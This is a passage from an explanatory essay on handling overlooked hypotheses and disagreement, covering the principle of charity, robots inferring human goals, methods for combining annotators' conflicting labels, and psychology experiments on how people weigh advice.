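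For the tribe, a day with prayer and sunshine is worth 9, and they expect a day without prayer to be worth 0. If they thought skipping the prayer had a 10% chance of surprising them and praying had none, they would skip it only if they valued the discovery at more than 90 (ignoring the effects on later days). Exploring in the hope of a surprise is therefore most attractive when the familiar options are poor.

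The tribe could also learn the truth without taking the risk, by listening to a neighbour who has never prayed and has seen the sun rise every day. A dissenter may have made the observations that your habits prevent you from making.

### How much probability to reserve

The model doesn't say where s and v should come from, and the doctor has the same difficulty with her catch-all. Her starting figure matters a great deal, as the table shows for a colleague with the record described earlier and a second, independent colleague who is equally reliable:

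| Starting credence in the catch-all | After one rejection | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

She can eventually change her mind if she starts with any figure above zero. But after the first rejection, she will probably carry on if she started at 0.01 and probably drop her list if she started at 0.2.

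Steele and Stefánsson offer a test of whether a probability is consistent with your other expectations. Suppose you give 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. If you expect that identifying the missing kind would, on average, make you more confident that it will be neither sunny nor cloudy, you should raise the 0.2 now. They make an exception if you expect something, such as a mind-altering drug, to distort your thinking in the meantime. The test can show that you don't really believe your figure, but a figure that passes can still be badly wrong.

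Sometimes you can make a decision without knowing exactly how likely it is that you've missed something. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. A policy-maker might favour it in every scenario she can describe and still reject it because of scenarios she may have overlooked. Suppose, for illustration, that she expects a gain of 10 in the scenarios on her list and a loss of 100 in the overlooked ones. She should go ahead only if the overlooked scenarios have a total probability below 1/11, or about 9%, so she should reject the proposal whether that probability is 20% or 40%. She still has to guess how bad the overlooked scenarios would be, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest judging this by the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies.

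The doctor's own record is the most natural source for her figure. If the final diagnosis was missing from her first list in 10 of her last 200 cases, 0.05 is a reasonable start. She should raise it if this case is unusual or her list is shorter than normal, and raise it further if every diagnosis on the list makes the test results improbable. (A poor fit can also help machines detect features missing from their models.) Her record probably undercounts the missing diagnoses, because it includes only those that somebody eventually found, and nobody goes back to check the diagnosis when a patient recovers without the right treatment.

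## Learning from behaviour that looks mistaken

People can disagree with you through what they do, without saying a word. Imagine that a friend is carrying a full cup of coffee to her desk. The direct route is four metres long, but she goes round the edge of the room, which takes six. You would have walked straight across. Her detour has at least four possible explanations:

- She made a slip, perhaps because she was thinking about something else.
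- She has a different goal, such as looking out of the window on the way.
- She knows something you don't, for instance that a floorboard is loose.
- She is taking account of something you haven't considered. The direct route passes an open laptop, and she doesn't want to spill coffee on it.

You may not think of the laptop, just as the doctor didn't think of a heart attack. If you decide your friend was careless, you have no reason to look for another explanation.

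### The principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied a harder version of this problem, in which you don't know the other person's language either. You need to know what they believe to work out what their words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume from the start that they are logical and mostly right about the world you share. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson saw it as a requirement for understanding anyone rather than as a kindness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes an interpreter who hears German speakers say "Schnee ist weiss" while pointing at fresh snow. If she assumes they are saying something true about what they see, she can work out that the sentence means that snow is white.

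An earlier maxim from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, quoted on a Lander University page on charity, also applies to disputes within one language. Quine thought that when someone says something startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference in how the two of you use words.

Charity can also lead you to project your own views onto other people. When Clara says that the piano was in the den, Ruth could charitably decide that "den" is Clara's name for the living room, and so mistake a disagreement for support. Ruth has some protection against this because Davidson's principle applies to everything Clara says, taken together. If the living room had three windows and Clara also says that the den had none, Ruth's translation makes Clara wrong about the windows instead of the piano.

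Sometimes you should expect people to be wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity", under which you attribute to others the beliefs you would have had in their place. If Clara left home before the family moved the piano, she has probably made an understandable mistake about where it is. But Ruth has to imagine herself in Clara's position, so she may still project her own habits of thought onto Clara.

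### How a machine infers a goal

A machine that learns people's goals by watching them needs an assumption much like charity. In the usual model, people tend to choose actions that serve their goals but don't always manage it:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The cost measures how badly an action serves the goal that the machine is evaluating, and β measures how closely the person's choices fit that goal. If β is 0, the person acts at random. As β grows, the probability that they choose the lowest-cost action approaches 1.

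The direct route is 4 metres long and the detour is 6, so your friend would take the direct route if she cared only about distance. But if she also dislikes passing the laptop as much as walking four extra metres, the direct route is as bad for her as walking 8 metres, and she would prefer the detour.

| β | Chance of the detour if only distance matters | Chance of the detour if the laptop matters too | Likelihood ratio for the laptop |
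|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 403 |

If you began with even odds and β is 1, seeing the detour should make you 88% confident that she cares about the laptop. Like Clara's record of naming the right room four times in five, β determines how much you can learn from one observation.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

Ideally, a machine could learn both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this is impossible. It divides a person into a goal and a "planner", which includes all the person's biases and turns the goal into actions, and the machine observes only the actions.

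Your friend may want to keep coffee off the laptop and always choose the best route for doing so, or she may want to soak the laptop and always choose the worst route for doing that. She would behave the same way in every room in either case, so watching her for longer wouldn't tell you which is true. In the formula above, reversing the signs of both β and the cost leaves their product unchanged. The usual model rules out the second interpretation only because it doesn't allow β to be negative.

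Occam's razor, the rule that you should prefer simpler explanations, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Describing the perverse version of your friend takes little more than two extra minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing. They require little beyond a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway.

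A realistic explanation of behaviour probably needs more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate their tastes from many such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this last claim.

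The result is alarming only if the machine isn't allowed to make any assumptions. Hardly anyone wants coffee in a laptop, so you can reasonably assume your friend doesn't, even before you watch her do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Their proof therefore supports something like Davidson's view, but for goals instead of meanings, because an observer has to start with some charity before looking at the evidence.

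It also makes projection a more serious worry, because people don't share all these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So when you call an action irrational, you also reveal something about your own background. Asking people what they want usually helps, but what they say they value can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

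The usual model's assumption that people's mistakes are random is also questionable. If someone means to get up early but switches off the alarm every morning, a machine using this model would become more confident each day that the person wants to stay in bed.

### Learning less when no goal fits

A machine can also misread behaviour because its list of possible goals is too short. If it considers only distance and the view from the window, it will take your friend's detour as evidence that she likes the view. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of error in a robot arm that people taught by moving it by hand (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020).

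The arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. When it learned from demonstrations, its model described each movement by three features: how efficient it was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop. A goal was a set of weights for how much each feature mattered. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so a person's input could only favour one set of weights over another. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β along with the weights. If a set of weights explains the movement well, β is high for that set. If none does, β is low for all of them, which is a sign that the list of features may be incomplete, as the rejection of her diagnoses was for the doctor. They call β "situational confidence" when they use it this way.

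When someone pushes the arm to correct it, the robot updates the weight on each feature like this:

new weight = old weight − step size × probability that the model can explain the push × change in the feature

Earlier methods in effect set that probability to 1. The robot estimates it by comparing the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, while someone levelling a tilted cup may lower it by accident but will use more force than lowering it required. In the second case, the robot should learn little about height from the push.

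Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people. When they asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot learned the right weights with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

In a later study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. The new method did about as well as one with a fixed β when the model included the feature they were correcting. When the model lacked that feature, the new method ended up closer to the movement people were trying to teach, and they reported fewer unwanted changes. In that case the robot avoided learning something false but still didn't learn what people wanted, so a person who cared about keeping the cup level would have to keep levelling it.

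The main weakness, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot can mistake a missing feature for noise. If the known features explain a movement fairly well, the robot may treat the rest as clumsiness. In one test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred, with a high β, that the laptop was what mattered.

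When a model can represent more goals, one of them is more likely to fit a movement by chance, so the robot needs more examples from more varied situations. The same is true when you watch your friend. If she cares only about distance and β is 1, she will take the detour 12% of the time, but she will take it five times in a row only about once in 40,000. Five detours would practically rule out carelessness. To rule out the view from the window as her reason, you would also need to watch her in a room where the laptop and the window are in different places.

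A low β doesn't always mean that a feature is missing, either. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Under the model, the best movement was to bring the cup down at once and keep it just above the table, so their natural movements looked clumsy. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a wrong list of goals from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

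### Indifference or inattention

Sometimes a person's behaviour is uninformative because they were attending to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and always keeps the cup upright, but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or keeping it upright may have taken all their attention.

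Their model gives each feature its own β, and the probability of a movement depends on each feature's β multiplied by its weight. If either is zero, the product is zero, so an indifferent teacher and an inattentive one would give the same demonstrations. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem but is milder, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

The robot instead looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names one, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. The person is now presumably paying attention to the laptop, so if the distance still varies widely, the person probably doesn't care about it.

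Merker and colleagues tested such requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. They scored what the robot learned on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 on average when the robot had named the neglected feature. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These differences are small, and the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't always do in practice.

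A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that people demonstrated well but discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, because otherwise it would waste its first questions correcting false conclusions. In simulations, this improved the score by an average of 13% after five questions, and by up to 30.8%, compared with a standard method of choosing questions.

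In a study with 12 people, discarding the false conclusions helped, as did telling people which feature to consider, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. But when people are told to consider only the laptop, their answers don't show how to balance it against everything else, and in some simulations the robot's performance began to fall after the first few questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

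### Adding what the model lacks

Both of those methods start from a given list of features, so they can reveal that someone neglected the laptop only if the laptop is on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that changes the list itself. When a person tells the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop, a language model makes up to three changes:

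1. It checks whether the existing features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
2. It guesses the broader purpose and widens the feature to match, for example from the laptop to all electronic devices.
3. It removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then uses demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. The researchers compared FLEX with a system that can only add features, one that starts with a long list and only removes them, and a language model that rewrites the whole list in one step. In simple simulated tasks, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 the worst, the average results were:

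| Change the list needed | Add only | Remove only | Rewrite in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Widen a feature | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove a feature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers also simulated a robot arm that received five corrections in a row while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the intended goal after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the systems that could only add or only remove features. These participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other systems made it move erratically.

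This is a large improvement on the 2020 robot, which could detect that it had no good explanation for a correction but could do little except learn less from it. Now the person can supply the missing feature in one sentence. Words help because a push alone shows only that the person wants the cup somewhere else, not that the laptop is the reason.

FLEX treats every correction as a sign of something the person cares about. The older method was designed to avoid this weakness, but FLEX has no equivalent of a low β for corrections that people make by mistake. It also ignores degree, so an instruction to stay "even further" from the laptop has no more effect than an instruction to stay away from it.

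The language model's guess about the person's purpose is charitable, but it can attribute common preferences to people who don't share them. The researchers report that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down on personal or counterintuitive ones. If you want the cup kept away from the laptop because your cat is asleep beside it, FLEX may also keep the cup away from your phone, yet bring it near the cat once the cat has moved to the sofa.

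## Separating differing perspectives from labelling mistakes

Suppose you want a program that detects toxic comments, and you pay five people to label the same 100 comments as toxic or harmless. All five call 10 of the comments toxic and 70 harmless. The other 20 contain a phrase that Ann, Ben and Cal take as a joke, while Dee and Eli take it as an insult to people like them. Nobody misclicks. To train the program in the usual way, you need one label for each comment, but the labels alone don't show whether people disagreed because they read the phrase differently or because someone misclicked.

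Most projects take a majority vote, which would label the 20 comments harmless. A vote also gives careless annotators (people who label data) as much weight as careful ones. Statisticians developed a correction for carelessness decades ago, but it makes things worse for Dee and Eli.

### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating the true labels and each person's error rates together, without an answer key. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on disagreement between annotators, trace many later methods back to it. If you knew the true labels, you could count each person's errors. If you knew how often each person made errors, you could work out which labels were probably true. You know neither, so you alternate between the two:

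1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how common each label is and how often each person mistakes one label for another.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each comment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The third step is the same kind of calculation that Ruth made about Clara's memory:

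probability that the true label is z ∝ frequency of z × P(Ann's label | z) × P(Ben's label | z) × …

Suppose half of all comments are toxic, one annotator is wrong 5% of the time, and two others are wrong 40% of the time. If the first annotator says "toxic" and the other two say "harmless", the odds that the comment is toxic are 19 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 8.4 to 1, so the method labels it toxic despite the majority. This improves on voting if each comment has one true label.

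### How a minority reading becomes an error

In the example with 100 comments, the first guess is that 10 are toxic and 90 are harmless. Ann, Ben and Cal match that guess perfectly, so their error rates are zero. Dee and Eli called 20 of the 90 "harmless" comments toxic, so each has an error rate of 22% on those 90. In the third step, the method treats the 20 disputed comments as certainly harmless, because three people who supposedly never miss a toxic comment called them harmless, and another round doesn't change the result.

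Dee's opinion now counts for less on every comment, including those that don't contain the phrase. When she labels a comment "toxic", the odds that it is toxic rise by a factor of only 4.5, whereas the same label from Ann is treated as conclusive. If you had hired three people who read the phrase as Dee does and two who read it as Ann does, the first guess would have been that 30 comments were toxic, and Ann would appear to miss two thirds of them.

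This method ignores the overlap between Dee's and Eli's flags. If each had wrongly flagged 22% of the 90 comments at random, they would both have flagged the same comment about four times and disagreed with each other about 31 times. Instead, they flagged the same 20 comments and never disagreed. Dawid and Skene's model cannot represent this pattern because it assumes that people's errors are independent once you know the true label. The pattern rules out random slips, but Dee and Eli could still share a misunderstanding.

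### Human label variation

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between people's labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent, annotators can reasonably differ over whether the reply means yes.

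Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2026), in *Position*, describe a case in which 100 people were told that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it followed that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two people said that it followed, 17 that it might or might not be true, and one that the first statement contradicted it. The 82 and the 17 probably differed over how "electronics" relates to "technological advances", but it is hard to see how the person who chose contradiction could have been right.

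Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators. A short comment may lack context, and a finer rating scale gives people more ways to differ. Members of a community have labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Xu and Jurgens also cite a 2025 study of four language tasks in which individual annotators' own answers were inconsistent about 25% of the time. Someone who wavers over a borderline comment hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but each answer may not reflect a settled perspective either.

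### Training on more than one answer

The simplest alternative to training a program on a single label is to train it on the whole distribution of labels, often called a soft label. In the electronics example, a program trained on the majority label learns to give "follows" a probability as close to 1 as it can, while one trained on the soft label does best by predicting 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01.

A distribution of labels doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time, so other programs predict each annotator's label separately. One common design uses a shared network to process the comment and a separate output for each annotator. This needs many labels from each person, so later designs represent each annotator by a list of numbers, which works for thousands of people who have each labelled only a few comments. Jury Learning, a 2022 system, lets you choose the make-up of a jury and predicts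 how its members would vote.

In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, researchers at the University of Melbourne and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, compared 14 training methods on six datasets. According to MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), the simpler methods, training on soft labels and training on each person's label as a separate example, usually did best. More elaborate methods, which trained the program directly on the researchers' new measures of success, generally did worse.

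Those measures were needed because ordinary accuracy counts only the top answer. The new measures are based on fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to several categories. The theory's standard measure of overlap takes the smaller of the two figures for each category and adds up the results. In the electronics example, a program that puts everything on "follows" overlaps with the human answers by 0.82. One that predicts 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 overlaps by 0.88, though ordinary accuracy would rate the two equally.

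To find out which measure to trust, the researchers asked lawyers to compare the programs' classifications of real requests for legal help. One of the new measures, soft micro F1, ranked the training methods much as the lawyers did. An older kind of score, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, could be misleadingly high. The lawyers compared classifications from only one private dataset, so their judgments are weak evidence about other kinds of text, such as toxic comments.

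### NUTMEG and one truth per group

Both soft labels and models of individual annotators preserve people's mistakes along with their perspectives. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove the mistakes first. They start from MACE, a 2013 relative of the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that a person labelling an item either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label by habit regardless of the item. NUTMEG keeps that assumption but lets each group of annotators have its own true label for each item.

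If you enter Dee and Eli in NUTMEG as a different group from the other three, it can label the 20 comments toxic for one group and harmless for the other without treating anyone's labels as mistakes. If Eli belonged to a larger group and flagged a comment that the rest of the group called harmless, NUTMEG would probably treat his label as noise.

Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 annotators, with 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items only five labels. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other methods became less accurate about the minority's views, because one label can't be right for two groups that differ. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels without becoming less accurate about the majority's. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG overestimated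 disagreement between groups that rarely differed, so on questions with right answers it would sometimes treat errors as differing perspectives.

Small minorities need far more labels. This table shows how often NUTMEG correctly identified the minority's view when the groups differed on 20% of items and annotators spammed 10% of the time:

| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% |
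|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

Since the groups agreed on the other 80% of items, assuming that the minority always agreed with the majority would be right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG did worse than that with a 10% minority and five labels per item. In that setting, about 59% of items would have no label from the minority, and NUTMEG has to infer the missing labels from the minority's labels on other items.

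Ivey and colleagues then trained language models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and tested how well the models predicted each group's labels. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels worked better than training on raw labels, majority votes or MACE's labels when they grouped raters by age, education or gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other. When Ivey and colleagues read the comments, they found that many disagreements were about whether a comment was sarcastic or whether friendly swearing is offensive, and the groups didn't capture those differences.

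NUTMEG's main weakness is that it still assumes a single truth, but for each group rather than for the whole population. When you group people by gender, a woman who disagrees with most other women about swearing looks like a spammer. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* also uses demographic groups, and it does especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. But Xu and Jurgens warn that for some tasks, such as judging sentiment, demographics don't consistently explain how people label.

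You could instead group people by how they label, which would put Dee and Eli together without asking about their background. Ivey and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Grouping this way could also give people who had all misread the instructions a "truth" of their own.

### Spam filters that remove dissenters

Many projects remove suspicious annotators before combining labels. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters that rely only on annotators' labels. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were available and still included answers from known spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers.

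Keeping everyone correctly classifies 85% of the people in the first dataset and 81% in the second. No filter ever beat that accuracy on the survey. Two of the three did on the harmful-language data, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, because beyond that the average label moves away from what genuine annotators said.

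The filters fail partly because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave labels that looked like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a sixth person clicks "harmless" on all 100 of your comments and so agrees with the majority on 90 of them. Dee agrees on only 80, so a filter that only counted agreement would remove Dee first. Dawid–Skene would give the sixth person's answers no weight, because that person says "harmless" whether or not a comment is toxic, but it would still mark Dee down.

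Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as how long people spend on each item and whether they pass test questions with clear answers. Their own list of spammers relied on such checks, which can also misjudge people. Still, this evidence respects the independence principle, because you aren't discounting Dee merely for her answers to the disputed questions. She has a perfect record on the 80 comments that everyone agrees about.

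### Whether variation is worth keeping for its own sake

So far the reason for keeping variation has been that it makes programs better at some task. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank think this isn't enough. They argue that researchers first treated variation as noise and then as a useful signal, and should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. On this view, there would be a reason to preserve group differences even in cases like NUTMEG's test on offensiveness, where doing so brought no measurable gain.

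Xu and colleagues focus mainly on the datasets that developers use to teach language models which answers people prefer. Major public datasets either use one annotator per example or merge several people's choices into one. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two such datasets and attributed less than a quarter of the disagreement to pure error. They want developers to recruit annotators who reflect the relevant population, publish each person's labels, and collect ratings as well as choices between two answers.

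One objection to treating disagreement as evidence is that some questions have a right answer. Plank accepts this for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as what the capital of Italy is. Questions that have a right answer but on which people disagree are harder. A program that learned to match public opinion about the capital of Pennsylvania would favour Philadelphia over the correct answer, Harrisburg, and the people who answered Philadelphia weren't expressing a value that needs protecting.

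The argument for preserving variation for its own sake therefore applies only after someone has separated that variation from error, which Xu and colleagues admit nobody can yet do reliably. Keeping all of the disagreement is a sensible default when less than a quarter of it is error. But that figure comes from questions about which answer people prefer, so it doesn't support the same default in geography or medicine.

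Even when a question has only one right answer, a program can learn from annotators' disagreement which examples are hard, without treating every answer as equally good. In *Don't waste a single annotation*, Wu, Li, Mu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators for their confidence and second choice, and combined these with their disagreements to make soft labels. They report that programs trained on these labels were more accurate and had better-calibrated confidence when tested against single correct labels.

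Dee and Eli may disagree with the other three because they know that the phrase began as a slur and the others have never heard this, rather than because they have a different perspective. If Dee explains and the others change their labels, the majority had been missing information, and keeping the 60–40 split would preserve their mistake. If they understand her and still think the phrase is a harmless joke, the split describes how people read it better than either label alone. Annotators' reasons don't always show which case applies, but you can't ask Dee for hers if you have already filtered her out.

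## How people and language models respond to dissent

Whether Ann, Ben and Cal would change their labels after hearing Dee's reasons depends on how people treat opinions that conflict with their own. Psychologists mostly study this with numerical judgments, because they can then measure exactly how much someone's answer changes.

### The standard advice experiment

A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise the first one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the participant moves:

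weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If you estimate a distance at 400 km, your adviser says 600 km and you settle on 480 km, you have moved 80 km of the 200 km between the two estimates, so you gave the advice a weight of 40%. A weight of 0% means you ignored the advice, and 100% means you adopted it. If you and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 50%.

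*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. How far they moved depended mainly on what the experimenters had said about the adviser. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers who seemed poor, 37% towards those described in neutral terms, and 48% towards those who seemed good. The true figures may be a little lower, because Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias and because researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

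The 48% is close to ideal only for an adviser who is as accurate as you are, for whom the right weight is 50%. If an expert's typical error is half the size of yours, the right weight is 80%.

### Splitting the difference or ignoring the advice

Giving advice an average weight of 39% can be almost as accurate as always splitting the difference, but it depends on how you reach that average. If your adviser is as accurate as you are, always splitting the difference cuts your average squared error to 50% of what it would be without advice. Always moving 39% of the way toward the advice cuts it to 52%. Ignoring 22% of the advice and splitting the difference the rest of the time also averages 39%, but only cuts the error to 61%.

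*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. It examines whether people decline advice, adopt it or compromise separately from how far they compromise. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely.

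Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, designed an experiment in which the best weight is easy to work out. Participants estimated a region's rainfall from several imperfect measurements. They then saw the estimate of a simulated adviser who had other measurements, and they knew how many the adviser had. In the first study, with German participants, the average weights were:

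| Who had usable measurements | Best weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 44% |
| Only the adviser | 100% | 89% |
| Only the participant | 0% | 8% |

People clearly took the quality of the advice into account, but they still gave some weight to their own blind guesses and a little to the adviser's. Their responses clustered around 0%, 50% and 100%, even when both sides had the same number of measurements.

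In a second study, 142 Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 44%, and 149 German students gave the same advice 37%. The German students' most common response was to ignore it, while the Chinese students' was to split the difference. An earlier comparison found that Japanese students took more advice than French ones, but its questions, such as when the Empire State Building was finished, were probably harder for the Japanese students, and people take more advice on hard questions. The rainfall task avoids that problem because it requires no local knowledge.

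The result may reflect age as well as culture. The Chinese students were about five years younger on average, and advice-taking changes with age, at least among the young. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave other people's estimates about as much weight as their own, while twenty-year-olds gave them a weight of only about 20%. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age among adults, which makes age a less likely explanation for the gap. They also found no effect of a country's individualism, but Schultze and Chen point out that the tasks in the combined studies varied so much that a modest cultural difference could have gone unnoticed.

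### Dropping the most distant opinions

People with several advisers also have to decide whose opinions to use. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 historical events, then showed them the guesses of two, four or eight other students. The participants kept their first answer about 39% of the time, although fewer than 5% of those first answers were correct.

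When people had four or eight advisers, the rule that best matched their final answers was to drop the one or two opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. Suppose you date an event to 1850, and four advisers say 1860, 1900, 1905 and 1910. You drop 1905 and 1910, average the other three dates, including your own, and get 1870. If you instead dropped the earliest and latest of the five dates, which would mean dropping your own, you would get 1888.

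Yaniv and Milyavsky found that this second rule, which trims the opinions furthest from the group, was more accurate with four or eight advisers, as was taking the median. Dropping outliers is therefore a good idea, but people drop the opinions furthest from their own instead of those furthest from the group. This also breaks the independence principle, since their main reason for discounting an adviser is that the adviser's answer is far from theirs.

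Even so, the advice helped a good deal. Participants' average error fell by 27% with two advisers and by 33% with eight.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Experiments on information cascades test whether people will abandon their own evidence. Like the surgeons in the earlier example, participants have a private clue and know what other people chose. A participant who wants to be right should go against their own clue whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

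Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that the average participant followed others against their own evidence only when the odds that this evidence was misleading exceeded 2 to 1. When following others would have paid better, most people did not do it. Carol, the third surgeon, faced odds of 2.3 to 1 that her own unfavourable evidence was misleading, so the average participant would only just have followed Ann and Bob.

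Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, that his method exaggerates the bias. Weizsäcker worked out when people should have followed others from how often each choice had turned out to be right in the recorded rounds. Some situations came up only a few times, so luck affected those figures. A clue that is right two thirds of the time by design might be right in only half of a small set of rounds. The participants knew how reliable the clues were designed to be, but could not have known about the bad luck.

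To show that this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who had correct beliefs but sometimes made mistakes, mostly when little was at stake. These players would usually abandon their clue once the chance that it was wrong passed 50%, but Weizsäcker's method estimated that threshold at 56% or 66%, depending on how often they made mistakes.

They then recalculated the results with the true reliability of the clues, using 13 experiments that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's:

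| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clue is wrong at which people abandon it half the time | 68% | 61% |
| How often people followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |

The bias remains, but the threshold is now about 1.6 to 1, and the cost is modest. People earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted their own clue. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias was almost absent. Practice may be part of the reason, since they recommend giving participants plenty of such situations to learn from.

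### Why people give advice too little weight

People resist some kinds of new information more consistently than others. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people who revise probabilities sometimes cling to their starting point and sometimes neglect it. Research on advice, by contrast, finds that people consistently favour their own opinion, which suggests that this bias has something to do with the other opinion coming from someone else.

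*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people stay too close to their own estimates when given advice. One is that you know your own reasons but not your adviser's, so your estimate seems better supported. The other is anchoring, which means you start from your first number and don't adjust it enough.

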